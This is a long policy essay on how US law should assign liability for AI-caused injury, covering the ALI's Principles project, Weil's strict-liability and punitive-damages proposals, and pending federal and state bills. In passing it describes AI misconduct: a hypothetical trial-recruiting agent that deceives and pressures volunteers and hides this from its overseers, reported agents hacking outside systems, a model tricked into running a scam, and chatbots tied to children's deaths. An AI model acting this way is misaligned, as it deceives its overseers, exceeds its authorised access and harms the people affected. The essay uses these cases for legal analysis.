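# Should AI Liability Be Developed by Courts and the American Law Institute or Fixed by Statute?

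## What the American Law Institute is drafting, and the case for leaving AI liability to courts

Under tort law, someone who suffers a wrongful injury can sue for compensation. In the United States, tort law is mainly state law and mainly common law, which judges make by deciding cases and later courts follow and adapt. A legislature can change or abolish a common-law rule by statute. Unless it does, the common law applies to new technology, including AI.

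Most claims over physical injury rest on negligence or products liability. Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care against foreseeable injury, so the court examines what the defendant did. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) summarizes products liability as making commercial sellers pay for injuries from products with a defective design, manufacture or accompanying information. In these cases the court looks mainly at the product. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. Courts apply it to some product defects and to unusual activities, such as blasting, that stay highly dangerous however careful people are. Under any of these theories, the injured person must also prove causation, which roughly means that the injury would not have happened without the carelessness, defect or dangerous activity.

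The American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, has no power to make law. It publishes Restatements, which set out existing case law as rules, and Principles of the Law, which cover areas with little settled law. Courts may adopt or ignore either. The best-known ALI text to become law is section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. By the mid-twentieth century, as Lawfare recounts, judges such as Roger Traynor of California had concluded that buyers of mass-produced goods could not see how the goods were made, and that manufacturers should pay for defects even when they had taken all reasonable care. The ALI published that idea as section 402A in 1965, and it became law state by state as courts in most states adopted it.

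The ALI's original section on products liability ran to about 14 pages. Its restatement of the subject in the 1990s ran to more than 300, because three decades of court decisions had accumulated. Mark Geistfeld, the New York University law professor who now leads the ALI's work on AI, gave these page counts in *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*, a May 2026 interview on Consumer Finance Monitor's podcast. The interview is the fullest public account of his thinking on the project.

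### The project so far

Geistfeld traces the project to a Palo Alto conference hosted by two policy research organizations, Carnegie and the RAND Corporation, in the fall after ChatGPT's release. The hosts worried that AI companies were not taking safety seriously enough and that they assumed nothing would bind them until Congress legislated. Geistfeld and a few other tort scholars came to tell attendees from the industry that they were already subject to tort liability. Some of these attendees then wanted to know more exactly what tort law required of them, and Geistfeld wrote a proposal with people from the industry and Carnegie.

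The ALI's Council approved the project in October 2024, with Geistfeld as reporter, the scholar who does the drafting. Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School has since joined as associate reporter. The American Law Institute's *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) limited the work to bodily injury and property damage, since separate Restatement projects deal with copyright, defamation and privacy. It also explained that the ALI chose to write Principles because there were too few AI cases to restate. The ALI writes Principles mainly for legislatures, agencies and private actors, but it will address them to courts when an area is very new.

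Although the text is not called a Restatement, Geistfeld says it will read like one, with rules, comments and examples, except that the notes will give reasoning where the case citations would normally be. The project draws on the Third Restatement of Torts, which is thousands of pages long and nearly complete. Geistfeld does not want to design the best rule from scratch. He thinks the ALI's members would probably reject such a rule, and that a court would have no reason to defer to it, because the ALI's expertise lies in drawing conclusions from existing law.

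Approval takes several rounds. The reporters write a Preliminary Draft for the project's advisers and for a consultative group of volunteer members, who need not be experts in the field, according to The ALI Adviser's *How ALI Works*. A later draft goes to the Council, and the full membership votes at an annual meeting. The advisers listed in the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* include federal appeals judges, plaintiffs' lawyers, leading tort scholars, and people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

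On June 26, 2026, the advisers met online to discuss Preliminary Draft No. 2. According to the ALI newsletter that opens with Jefferson's *Strengthening the Institutions We Share*, the draft has five opening sections, almost entirely new, that build the project around AI models and systems instead of computer algorithms, and three heavily revised sections on whether AI is a product or a service. It did not yet cover the definition of a defect. The ALI then scheduled a meeting in Philadelphia on October 30, 2026, to discuss a further Preliminary Draft. Members did not vote on any of this at their 2026 annual meeting, so the first possible vote is in May 2027.

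Geistfeld expects the whole project to take "easily a decade" but to matter sooner, because courts cite American Law Institute (ALI) drafts. The Supreme Court of Hawaii, for example, adopted the punitive-damages standards in the new Restatement on tort remedies before the ALI had published the official volume. But the ALI's *Project Life Cycle* restricts Preliminary and Council Drafts to project participants and the Council, so a trial judge with an AI case today has nothing from this project to adopt.

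### The argument for courts

That judge can still apply ordinary negligence, which is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers now, according to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. The 2026 article defends negligence as the main basis for governing foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build. Anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk of physical injury owes a duty of reasonable care. That covers a developer who lets thieves copy a dangerous model, causes harm by using a model inside the company, or gives a powerful model that works perfectly to someone plainly unfit to have it. Products liability covers these cases poorly or not at all, because they may involve no commercial sale or no defect.

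Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability might lead developers to withhold models that do more good than harm. A model that helps defenders find software flaws protects many people who never pay the developer. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the harm when a criminal misuses the model but would collect nothing for that wider protection. A court deciding what care was reasonable can consider both the harm and the benefit.

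*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) reaches a similar view by considering automated cars. Products liability covers a crash caused by a self-driving car's flawed programming, and negligence covers one caused by the mistake of a human driver in a partly automated car. The article says this holds provided that someone can fairly attribute the accident to a human act or omission. Most of the dispute over AI is about how often that will be possible.

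Courts can also learn by waiting for facts. The 1990s products Restatement left software to judges after its drafters considered the question and found too few cases. Geistfeld told Consumer Finance Monitor that every issue he expected to be easy has turned out to be complicated. That is a fair argument against writing detailed rules early, in a statute or anywhere else, though waiting does not help the people injured in the meantime.

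Neither reporter wants to rely on tort law alone. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to disclose their safety measures, and Geistfeld would let courts use those disclosures to judge what a careful company does. Where a statute and tort law conflict, he accepts that the statute prevails. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of liability gives developers a reason not to investigate or reveal new dangers, even though society depends heavily on them to find those dangers. He calls liability on its own inadequate and in some respects perverse, and he wants regulators or neutral experts to check developers before harm occurs. In defending the common law, he argues for negligence over other liability rules, without ruling out regulation.

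### Product or service

Injured people who sue over software usually plead both negligence and products liability, and the judge must decide which applies. For most of the history of products liability, no one needed to define "product" because products were physical objects. New York's highest court noted only a few years ago that it had never defined the term.

Geistfeld argues that tangibility mattered because a manufacturer's safety decisions are fixed in the finished object, so a court can evaluate the object without examining the manufacturer's conduct. By that reasoning, intangible software could also qualify as a product. But tort law has rarely treated information as defective, because it is hard to say what the correct design of information would be. Early social media rulings treated content as a service, subject to negligence, and the method of delivery as a product. Geistfeld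 argues that this distinction is useless for AI because everything a model produces is information, so every model would be a service. The reporters therefore need a theory of which information counts as a product. Their advisers were lukewarm about the first attempt, and the June draft was the second. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service.

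If AI is a product, the next question is what counts as a defect. Under the Third Restatement, a product malfunctions when it departs from what the manufacturer intended, and a malfunction brings strict liability. This works for an airbag, which the manufacturer intends to inflate under certain physical conditions. If it does so and the passenger is still hurt, it has not malfunctioned. But AI developers tend to specify safety measures as outcomes, such as filtering harmful content, so any harmful output that gets through departs from what the developer intended, however good the filter. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, calls this a "perfection tax", because the developer becomes strictly liable for every failure of a measure it added to reduce harm. He would return to what he takes to be the original meaning of section 402A and ask whether the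 system performed more dangerously than consumers would expect after an adequate warning. This test relies heavily on warnings, which a bystander or an unconscious patient never sees.

### Who owes what, and how to judge an agent

Several companies contribute to an AI system. One trains a base model, another adapts it, and a third offers it to users. Geistfeld would assign each duty to the company that can carry it out. The base developer would answer for the original training data, which only it chooses. A company that fine-tunes the model, by training it further on specialized data, would answer for the data it adds. Monitoring would fall to whichever company can see the system in use, often the deployer. The first phase of the project covers these providers and leaves the liability of users for later.

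Many scholars think negligence fails at the next step, because nobody can look inside a model and see why it acted. Geistfeld considers the problem real but overstated. Companies build many agents to replace human labor in settings such as online transactions, where the people dealing with them need to know what to expect. He therefore suggests, as a starting point, holding the agent to the standard of a reasonable person. A court would compare the agent's behavior with what a careful human would have done. It would not need to examine the model's internals, just as it does not need to read a human defendant's mind. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, also find that conventional tort standards can avoid many black-box problems because they depend on conduct and outcomes.

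This shows that the agent behaved badly, but not yet that a particular company was careless. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts let the jury infer carelessness from the behavior alone when a model plainly malfunctions, or behaves in a way that closely resembles a crime or an intentional tort. A stronger version would make the developer disprove carelessness. Geistfeld expects "targeted rules of strict liability" for cases in which opacity still prevents proof, but he has not said publicly which cases those are.

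The standard argument for applying strict liability to all AI companies is that a company that pays for every injury has the right incentive to be safe, and can insure itself and spread the cost through its prices. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that this leaves out the insurance that victims already hold. If someone has $50,000 of medical bills, her health insurer covers them. Under general strict liability, the company's insurer must stand ready to cover them as well, so the public pays for both policies through health premiums and product prices. Strict liability would make such overlaps more common. Potential victims gain only if the added safety is worth more to them than the added insurance cost.

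Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same health insurance policies. Health insurers do not raise a customer's premium for using risky AI products, so the customer has no financial reason to avoid them. Logue would make the AI company pay for some physical harms under a federal compensation statute. Both points seem right, and the choice between them depends on how much extra care strict liability would produce and how much the duplicate cover would cost. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect insurers to develop AI cover much as they did cyber insurance, now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. That bears on whether companies could buy insurance, but does not resolve Geistfeld's worry about its total cost.

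### A dosing agent in a hospital

Suppose a medical software company fine-tunes an AI lab's general model to set drug doses and sells the resulting agent to a hospital. The agent sets a blood thinner for a 70-year-old woman with weak kidneys at three times the proper dose. A nurse administers it, and the patient has a serious bleed.

Under Geistfeld's scheme, the lab had to take reasonable care in choosing and testing what went into the base model. The software company had to take reasonable care with the medical data it added, which should have included patients with kidney disease, and with safeguards such as a maximum dose. The hospital had to take reasonable care in monitoring the agent and acting on earlier errors. It is also liable for its own staff under ordinary malpractice law, and a nurse who ignored an obviously wrong dose may be the easiest for the patient to sue.

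She must prove carelessness, causation and injury to win against the software company. No competent pharmacist would have ordered that dose, so the agent failed the reasonable-person standard, and with Ramakrishnan's inference she could reach a jury on that fact alone. Without the inference, her lawyers need expert witnesses and the company's internal documents. If the court classes the agent as a product, she can argue that a dose ceiling was a feasible, safer design, without addressing the company's conduct.

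Causation then raises two questions, the first being whether the overdose caused the bleed. If 2% of such patients bleed at the right dose and 6% at the triple dose, two-thirds of the bleeds at the triple dose are due to the overdose, and she meets the civil standard of more likely than not. If the overdose had raised the risk only to 3%, the share would be one-third and she would lose.

Second, the court must decide whether the company's carelessness caused the overdose. That is simple if her complaint is the missing ceiling, because a ceiling would have stopped the dose. If her complaint is poor training data, it may be hopeless. Suppose careless data selection produced 6 bad doses in every 10,000, and good data would still have produced 4. Carelessness accounts for a third of the errors, but nobody can tell which ones, so all six patients lose.

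### The doubters, and the problem of causation

Many tort scholars think AI cases will often look like that last one. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that the literature has been largely hostile to negligence, and names Matthew Scherer, Renee Henson and Gabriel Weil among those who would use strict liability for at least some AI. Anat Lior, another of these scholars, told Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that tort law depends on knowing what can go wrong, and that with AI both everything and nothing is foreseeable. She also worries about the legal link between the wrongdoer and the harm. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that research on responsible AI has done more to prevent harm than to settle who is responsible and who pays afterwards, particularly when the harm crosses borders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is uncertain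 whether existing liability law can cope, partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk.

Geistfeld has a decent answer on foreseeability. A developer has to foresee only the general kind of accident, not the particular one. For example, a developer can foresee that a diagnostic model trained only on white men will do worse on everyone else, and that someone will ask a chatbot how to build a bioweapon. Some AI behavior will still surprise everyone, as human behavior does.

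Abraham and Sharkey defend tort law but raise a different doubt. They think some uses of AI call for negligence, others for products liability or strict liability, and others for rules from a legislature. For centuries, though, the common law has moved toward one general standard of care. For them, the critical question is whether courts can apply several standards to what superficially looks like one technology.

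Geistfeld concedes that if a company has a duty of care but no victim can ever prove causation, the proper legal conclusion is that the company owes no duty. A right without a remedy is also a separate problem under several state constitutions. But he would not excuse plaintiffs from proving causation just because it is hard to prove.

Courts have faced this problem before, with mixed results. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California let women injured by the drug DES recover from manufacturers according to market share, because they could not show who had made the pills their mothers took. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior 2024) considers whether that doctrine could apply to AI, but courts in several other states rejected it, and the hospital patient already knows who made her dosing agent. Some states have a rule that fits better, which lets a patient recover for the lost chance when a doctor's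 carelessness reduced her odds of survival. Under that rule, each of the six patients would collect a third of her damages, and the company would pay in total for the two injuries its carelessness added. Courts have mostly limited the rule to medical malpractice. Geistfeld names malpractice cases, along with those involving drugs and toxic chemicals, as the nearest models for AI. As of May 2026 the reporters had not yet worked deeply on causation, which he expects to be among the most contentious parts of the project.

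## The case for statutes that make AI developers liable

If the ALI needs a decade to finish its Principles, AI developers will spend much of that time guessing what they owe when a model hurts someone. A legislature could tell them sooner. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, is a leading advocate of setting AI liability by statute. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability should be the main tool for governing advanced AI, and adds that he is not arguing for judge-made law.

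### Why legislate

An injured person rarely knows how a developer trained its model or what its safety tests found. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, says in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that proving negligence or a defect is an "impossible burden" for such people. "Impossible" is too strong, because a plaintiff can usually demand a company's documents once a judge lets the case proceed. But this is expensive, and the documents may not contain the evidence that negligence law requires.

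Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, uses a car accident to explain the difficulty with negligence law. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether he needed such a large car. Similarly, if a developer does the standard safety testing and a criminal then tricks the model into running a huge scam, the developer is probably not liable, even if its engineers knew the safeguards would fail. The court is unlikely to ask whether the developer should have released the model at all. Ramakrishnan reads the duty of care more broadly, so this is partly a dispute about what negligence already covers.

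Supporters of legislation also worry about contracts that require an AI lab's customers to repay whatever the lab has to pay victims, an arrangement called indemnification. In the hospital example, the software company would pay for the lab's mistakes as well as its own. The patient could still sue the lab, since she signed nothing with it, but the lab would have less reason to be careful. Arnold (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, told senators that a few powerful developers will be able to impose such terms on smaller firms that can neither prevent the harm nor afford to pay for it. Courts can refuse to enforce unfair contracts, but they seldom do so when both parties are businesses.

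Another argument for statutes is timing. Courts decide only the cases that people bring, so a developer learns the rule after someone has been hurt. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, points out that courts have no credible way to announce their policies in advance. If AI capabilities jump suddenly, early cases will not get through the courts in time to make anyone more careful. This argument assumes that legislatures are quicker, but three years after Arnold addressed that Senate forum in November 2023, members of Congress were still circulating drafts.

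The last argument is that ordinary liability fails in a catastrophe, whichever rule a court applies. A company can lose only what it has, and in the worst cases no court would be left to hear a claim. Suppose a company worth $500 billion releases a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but because the company cannot lose more than $500 billion, its own expected loss is $50 million. It therefore has a financial reason to spend up to $50 million on prevention, but not the full $1 billion.

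### Weil's proposal

Weil's answer has three parts, which he was still presenting together in early 2026, according to Harvard College (2026).

He would start with strict liability, by treating advanced AI, like blasting, as an "abnormally dangerous" activity. Only a few companies train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, so the activity is plainly uncommon. The main dispute is whether it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Courts could adopt this part without a statute if they came to believe training and releasing such models is dangerous enough, but a judge who thinks careful developers can keep the risk low would refuse.

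Strict liability gives developers a reason to invent new precautions and to hold back models that no known precaution makes safe, whereas negligence requires only established precautions. Geistfeld objects that the public would pay for duplicate insurance, and Ramakrishnan objects that developers would withhold models whose benefits go mostly to other people. Weil would reward developers for those benefits through grants, tax credits or prizes, while still making them pay for the harm. This is the standard solution, but it requires the government to identify the right models to subsidize.

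Strict liability would also remove one of the causation problems in the hospital example, where all six patients lose because nobody can tell which overdoses were due to careless training. Each patient would need to show only that the agent's dose caused the bleed, so all six could collect. The company would also pay for the four injuries that reasonable care would not have prevented.

The second part of Weil's proposal uses punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. When an AI system causes an accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, he would make the company pay for the catastrophic risk it took. Courts have the power to do this, but he concedes it is a lot to ask of them. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness. Courts have never based them on a disaster that did not happen, and he sees no way for them to relax these limits for AI alone.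 He therefore thinks a legislature is more likely to make the change.

Only a legislature could enact the third part, compulsory liability insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities. To release a model, a developer would have to persuade an insurer to sell it an affordable policy, or investors to put up enough capital for it to insure itself. This would let a more cautious party say no even when the developer's own managers dismiss the danger. The insurance requirement depends on the rest of the scheme, because a company that never has to pay for an accident has little to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, told California's advisers that insurance probably will not work without liability.

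### Pricing a catastrophe

Weil illustrates the punitive damages with a hypothetical clinical trial. An AI agent has trouble recruiting volunteers to test a risky drug, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its human overseers. One hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. The jury finds that using this agent carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. That amount is divided among the 100 victims, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages.

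Unless an accident like this was certain to happen, the $2 billion in the example is too low, because the company will pay it only some of the time. The court should instead divide the expected catastrophic loss by the chance of an accident that leads to a payment.

Take the illustrative model with the expected loss of $1 billion again. If releasing it leads to a compensable accident one time in ten, each accident must carry $10 billion in punitive damages:

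($10 trillion × 1/10,000) ÷ 1/10 = $10 billion

The largest technology companies could pay that. But if compensable accidents happen only one time in 1,000, the charge for each must be $1 trillion, which would again make the company insolvent. The size of the charge depends on how many small accidents occur for every catastrophe, which is 1,000 in the first case and ten in the second. Weil uses the same two ratios and accepts that with only ten warnings per catastrophe, punitive damages are unlikely to deter the most extreme risks. If a company could pay at most $50 billion, there would need to be at least 200 accidents per $10 trillion catastrophe for the charge to work.

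Nobody knows the true ratio, and developers could worsen it by training their models to avoid small accidents without reducing the risk of a large one. Weil would award punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way to prevent the small accident would also have reduced the risk of the large one. If such warning accidents turn out to be rare, he would consider requiring government approval for new models, as the Food and Drug Administration does for drugs. Compulsory insurance does not solve the problem either, because insurers also have no financial reason to prevent losses beyond the policy's limit. California and New York do not let insurers cover punitive damages, so their legislatures would have to change that rule too.

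The Constitution is another obstacle to large punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court struck down punitive damages that were 500 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected a ratio of 145 to 1 and wrote that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process. The ratio in Weil's clinical trial is 200 to 1. If compensation were $10 million, the ratio for the $10 billion charge would be 1,000 to 1.

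His best precedent is *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did. But that potential harm would have fallen mainly on the plaintiff. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people who are not parties to the lawsuit. Almost all the victims of an AI catastrophe would not be parties to the suit.

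A statute can abolish the malice requirement, but it cannot override due process limits on punitive damages. It might still help those awards survive review, because courts compare them with the civil penalties that legislatures have set for similar conduct. A state could also collect the money itself as a penalty, but the constitutional ban on excessive fines would then apply. Weil acknowledges that courts dislike punitive damages that are high multiples of compensatory damages, but the problem looks worse than he suggests, because courts are most likely to strike down the part of his plan that deals most directly with catastrophe.

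### What the bills would change

None of the main bills includes that part. The broadest is the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), the AI LEAD Act, which the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. Individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could all sue in federal court. A plaintiff could win in four ways, by proving that:

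- the developer designed the system carelessly;
- it carelessly failed to give adequate warnings or instructions;
- the system did not live up to an express promise about it; or
- the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when sold or distributed.

The last is strict liability, because the developer's care is no defense. In every case, the plaintiff must also prove that the failure or defect caused the harm.

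The bill would void contract terms that waive a victim's rights or unreasonably limit liability. A company that uses an AI system would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. It would also be liable in place of a developer that is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach. In the hospital example, the patient could sue both the lab and the software company without first arguing over whether the agent is a product. The hospital could probably leave the federal case if those companies could pay, but the patient could still bring an ordinary malpractice claim against it. States could keep stronger protections. The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* welcomed the bill soon after parents told senators about children who died following abuse by chatbots.

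The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced around October 1, 2026, is narrower. It followed disclosures by AI companies that their models had hacked outside systems, including government websites. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported that existing law may offer no clear answer on such hacks. Liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, depends on what a person knew or intended. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), a federal appeals ruling means that an AI agent cannot violate that law, but the person using it might.

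*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026), describes a US Senate bill that would amend the hacking law to make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Developers would be liable if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is low for a crime. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases, and existing law already gives many hacking victims a civil claim.

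On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when AI agents harm them, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). This matters most to people who never bought or used the system and so never agreed to any terms. The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

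The Future of Life Institute published two model bills for states in July 2026. One would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims and attorneys general could sue and would have to prove only that the model caused the catastrophe. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. This closes a loophole Arnold had identified, in which developers who are liable only for stolen weights can escape liability by publishing them.

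This bill is simple for victims but does little about the bankruptcy problem. Strict liability would begin only once the damage is large, which is when the developer is least able to pay. The institute's summary mentions neither compulsory insurance nor payments for near misses. A developer whose model killed 99 people, one short of the threshold for strict liability, might face only ordinary tort law.

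The Future of Life Institute's other bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, has no such threshold. It would declare frontier models to be products and their developers to be manufacturers. Anyone with a products liability claim under state law could sue, but would still have to prove a defect and causation. To make that easier, developers would have to keep test results and records of the model's behavior for six years. If a developer failed to produce them, the court could assume they were unfavorable to the developer.

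Both of the institute's bills are templates for state legislators to introduce. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Bills not passed before the new Congress opens in January 2027 will lapse, and the AI LEAD Act would then need a new lead sponsor because Durbin is retiring. Trahan's draft appeared less than a month before the midterm elections and makes more sense as a Democratic plan for the next Congress than as a bill for the current one. Republican resistance remains strong. Hawley's position puts him at odds with the White House and much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), and most of his Republican colleagues at a September hearing emphasized competition with China.

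### What states have enacted

States have acted faster by passing narrower laws. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, foreseeability and the plaintiff's share of the blame. The practical effect is probably small because few courts would have accepted the autonomy defense, but defendants no longer have any reason to try it.

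SB 243, another California law in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts and to give minors extra protection, including regular reminders that they are talking to a machine. Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The plaintiff does not have to persuade a jury that reasonable care required a protocol, because the statute already requires one. Several states passed laws of this type in 2025, and Ryan, Vance and Boley (2026), in *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk*, treat these new rights to sue as a growing concern for insurers.

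California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act take a less direct approach. They require large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and they let the state fine those that don't. Geistfeld would let courts use these disclosures. Neither law lets injured people sue over a violation, but a plaintiff can show a jury the published plan and argue that the company did not follow it. This partly solves the information problem without changing tort law. However, a company that expects plaintiffs to quote its plan may promise as little as the law allows.

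### Restating the law or fixing it too early

Critics object, with some reason, that bills like the AI LEAD Act mostly repeat existing law. The strict liability route closely follows section 402A, the ALI's text from 1965. The design test, which asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, comes almost word for word from the ALI's 1990s products Restatement, and so does the rule that lets a jury infer a defect from the accident itself. The law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* also traces parts of the bill to a model act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts state laws.

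Supporters of a statute reply that applying familiar rules to AI would be a real change. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel 2025) observes that American courts have usually classed software as a service, and the ALI's reporters are still working on when AI counts as a product. Congress could settle the question for federal claims in one sentence. Arnold expects that a federal answer would also prompt states to settle it. People can also support legislation while respecting judges' work. At the September hearing, Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, praised the common law's flexibility and also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

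The complaint that Congress would fix the law too early is harder to answer. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that Hawley's proposals would set back American AI and the economy. That depends on how much liability the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would add, which is difficult to predict because of how the Act is drafted. Its definition of an AI system covers software that makes recommendations by "algorithmic or computational methods", which could include a great deal of ordinary software.

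The bill also combines two ALI texts that treat design differently. A plaintiff suing for negligence usually has to show a safer alternative design. The bill does not define "defective" for strict liability, so a plaintiff with no alternative design would try that route instead. Judges would spend years deciding whether Congress meant to allow it, a question the statute was supposed to answer. Geistfeld may also persuade the ALI to recommend a different test for AI, based on what consumers expect after an adequate warning. State courts could adopt that test for state claims, but federal claims would still follow Congress's wording.

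The Future of Life Institute's product bill avoids most of this. It declares that models are products, leaves the meaning of "defect" to each state's existing law, and lists factors for courts to consider, such as testing and human control. Courts could keep revising the test for defects as they learned how AI systems fail.

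## The case for statutes that limit liability or override state law

Some people want a statute because they expect courts to make AI developers pay too much, or under too many different rules. They want Congress or the states to set limits before that happens.

The strongest argument for overriding state law is that a developer trains one model and offers it everywhere. Suppose a jury in Ohio finds a chatbot defective because it answered a question about drug doses, and a jury in Texas finds it defective because it refused such a question and left the user to guess. One model cannot satisfy both verdicts, and training a separate model for each state is impractical. The company will probably design for whichever state awards the largest damages, so people elsewhere get a design that their own courts and legislators never chose. In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, Thierer cited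 several papers on federal preemption, including one by Kevin Frazier on the limits of a state's power beyond its borders. However, makers of cars and drugs have long sold one design under fifty tort systems, so the differences between states are a burden but don't make a single design impossible.

Juries also see a design only after it has hurt someone. Suppose doctors make 40 serious dosing errors per 10,000 patients and an AI agent makes ten. The ten injured patients can sue, but the 30 the agent spared never learn of it. If juries treat every error as proof of a bad design and award $500,000 each time, the developer pays $5 million, or $500 per patient treated. If a hospital pays for few of its doctors' errors because few patients sue, it may find the agent too expensive and go back to relying on doctors, who make more errors. Negligence law should prevent this, but supporters of limits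 doubt that jurors can ignore the injured person in front of them.

### Safe harbors

A safe harbor is a liability shield that a defendant earns by meeting conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed one in June 2025 with the RISE Act, which covers AI tools that doctors, lawyers, engineers and other licensed professionals use to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a specification of how the model should behave and a model card describing the model's testing and performance. The developer would also have to tell professionals about known limits and failures, and update all of this within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new failure.

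In return, a client could not sue the developer over the tool's errors. The client could still sue the developer for recklessness, fraud or deliberate misconduct, and the professional for malpractice. A developer that prefers secrecy could ignore the conditions and remain open to suit.

Under the bill, if a doctor had used the dosing agent in the hospital example, the patient could not sue the lab or the software company for ordinary carelessness, even if their training data was poor, as long as their documents were up to date. She could sue the doctor, but a doctor who read the documents and reasonably trusted the tool may not have been careless either, in which case nobody pays. The bill makes sense when the professional can catch the error, which becomes less likely as the tools outperform their users. Like the AI LEAD Act, it will need a new sponsor if it lapses in January 2027, because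 Lummis is leaving the Senate.

California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have had the state attorney general approve independent organizations to set safety standards and certify the models that met them. Certification would have been voluntary. In a lawsuit over injury or property damage, one version of the bill would have had the court presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. This presumption is weaker than immunity, since a plaintiff with damaging internal documents could still win, and it would not help against a strict liability claim. The bill's main weakness is that developers would choose and pay their own certifiers, so lenient certifiers would attract the most business unless the attorney general removed them. The bill did not pass in 2025.

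A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have required less of developers. It would have shielded a frontier developer from liability for catastrophes, including those with 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer could have published a poor safety plan, followed it carelessly and still qualified for the shield. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would do nearly the opposite, imposing strict liability at about the same threshold. Illinois legislators have since passed a different frontier bill, SB 315, on transparency.

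### Dean Ball's objections to tort law

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, argues more broadly in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that American innovation has tended to happen where the law limits liability, citing COVID vaccines, rocket launches, cell towers and social media. Software has had similar protection informally, because most tort law concerns physical harm and developers disclaim liability for other harms in their terms of service. Ball expects AI to end this protection. Judges and scholars built strict products liability largely without a vote by any legislature, and they could extend it to AI in the same way.

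The list is weaker evidence than it looks. Rocket companies must carry insurance for harm to bystanders, and the government may cover losses above the insured amount, so bystanders keep their claims. Cars, aircraft and drugs also developed quickly while their makers could be sued.

Ball would prefer that contracts allocate most losses. AI systems acting for the developer and the customer could negotiate terms in moments, with a florist getting more generous cover than a hospital. In exchange, the developer would be protected from tort claims. A reader replied that this does not settle the hard case, in which a careless developer injures a bystander who never agreed to anything. Ball suggests the contracts could also compensate third parties, but the companies signing them have little reason to be generous to strangers unless the law requires it.

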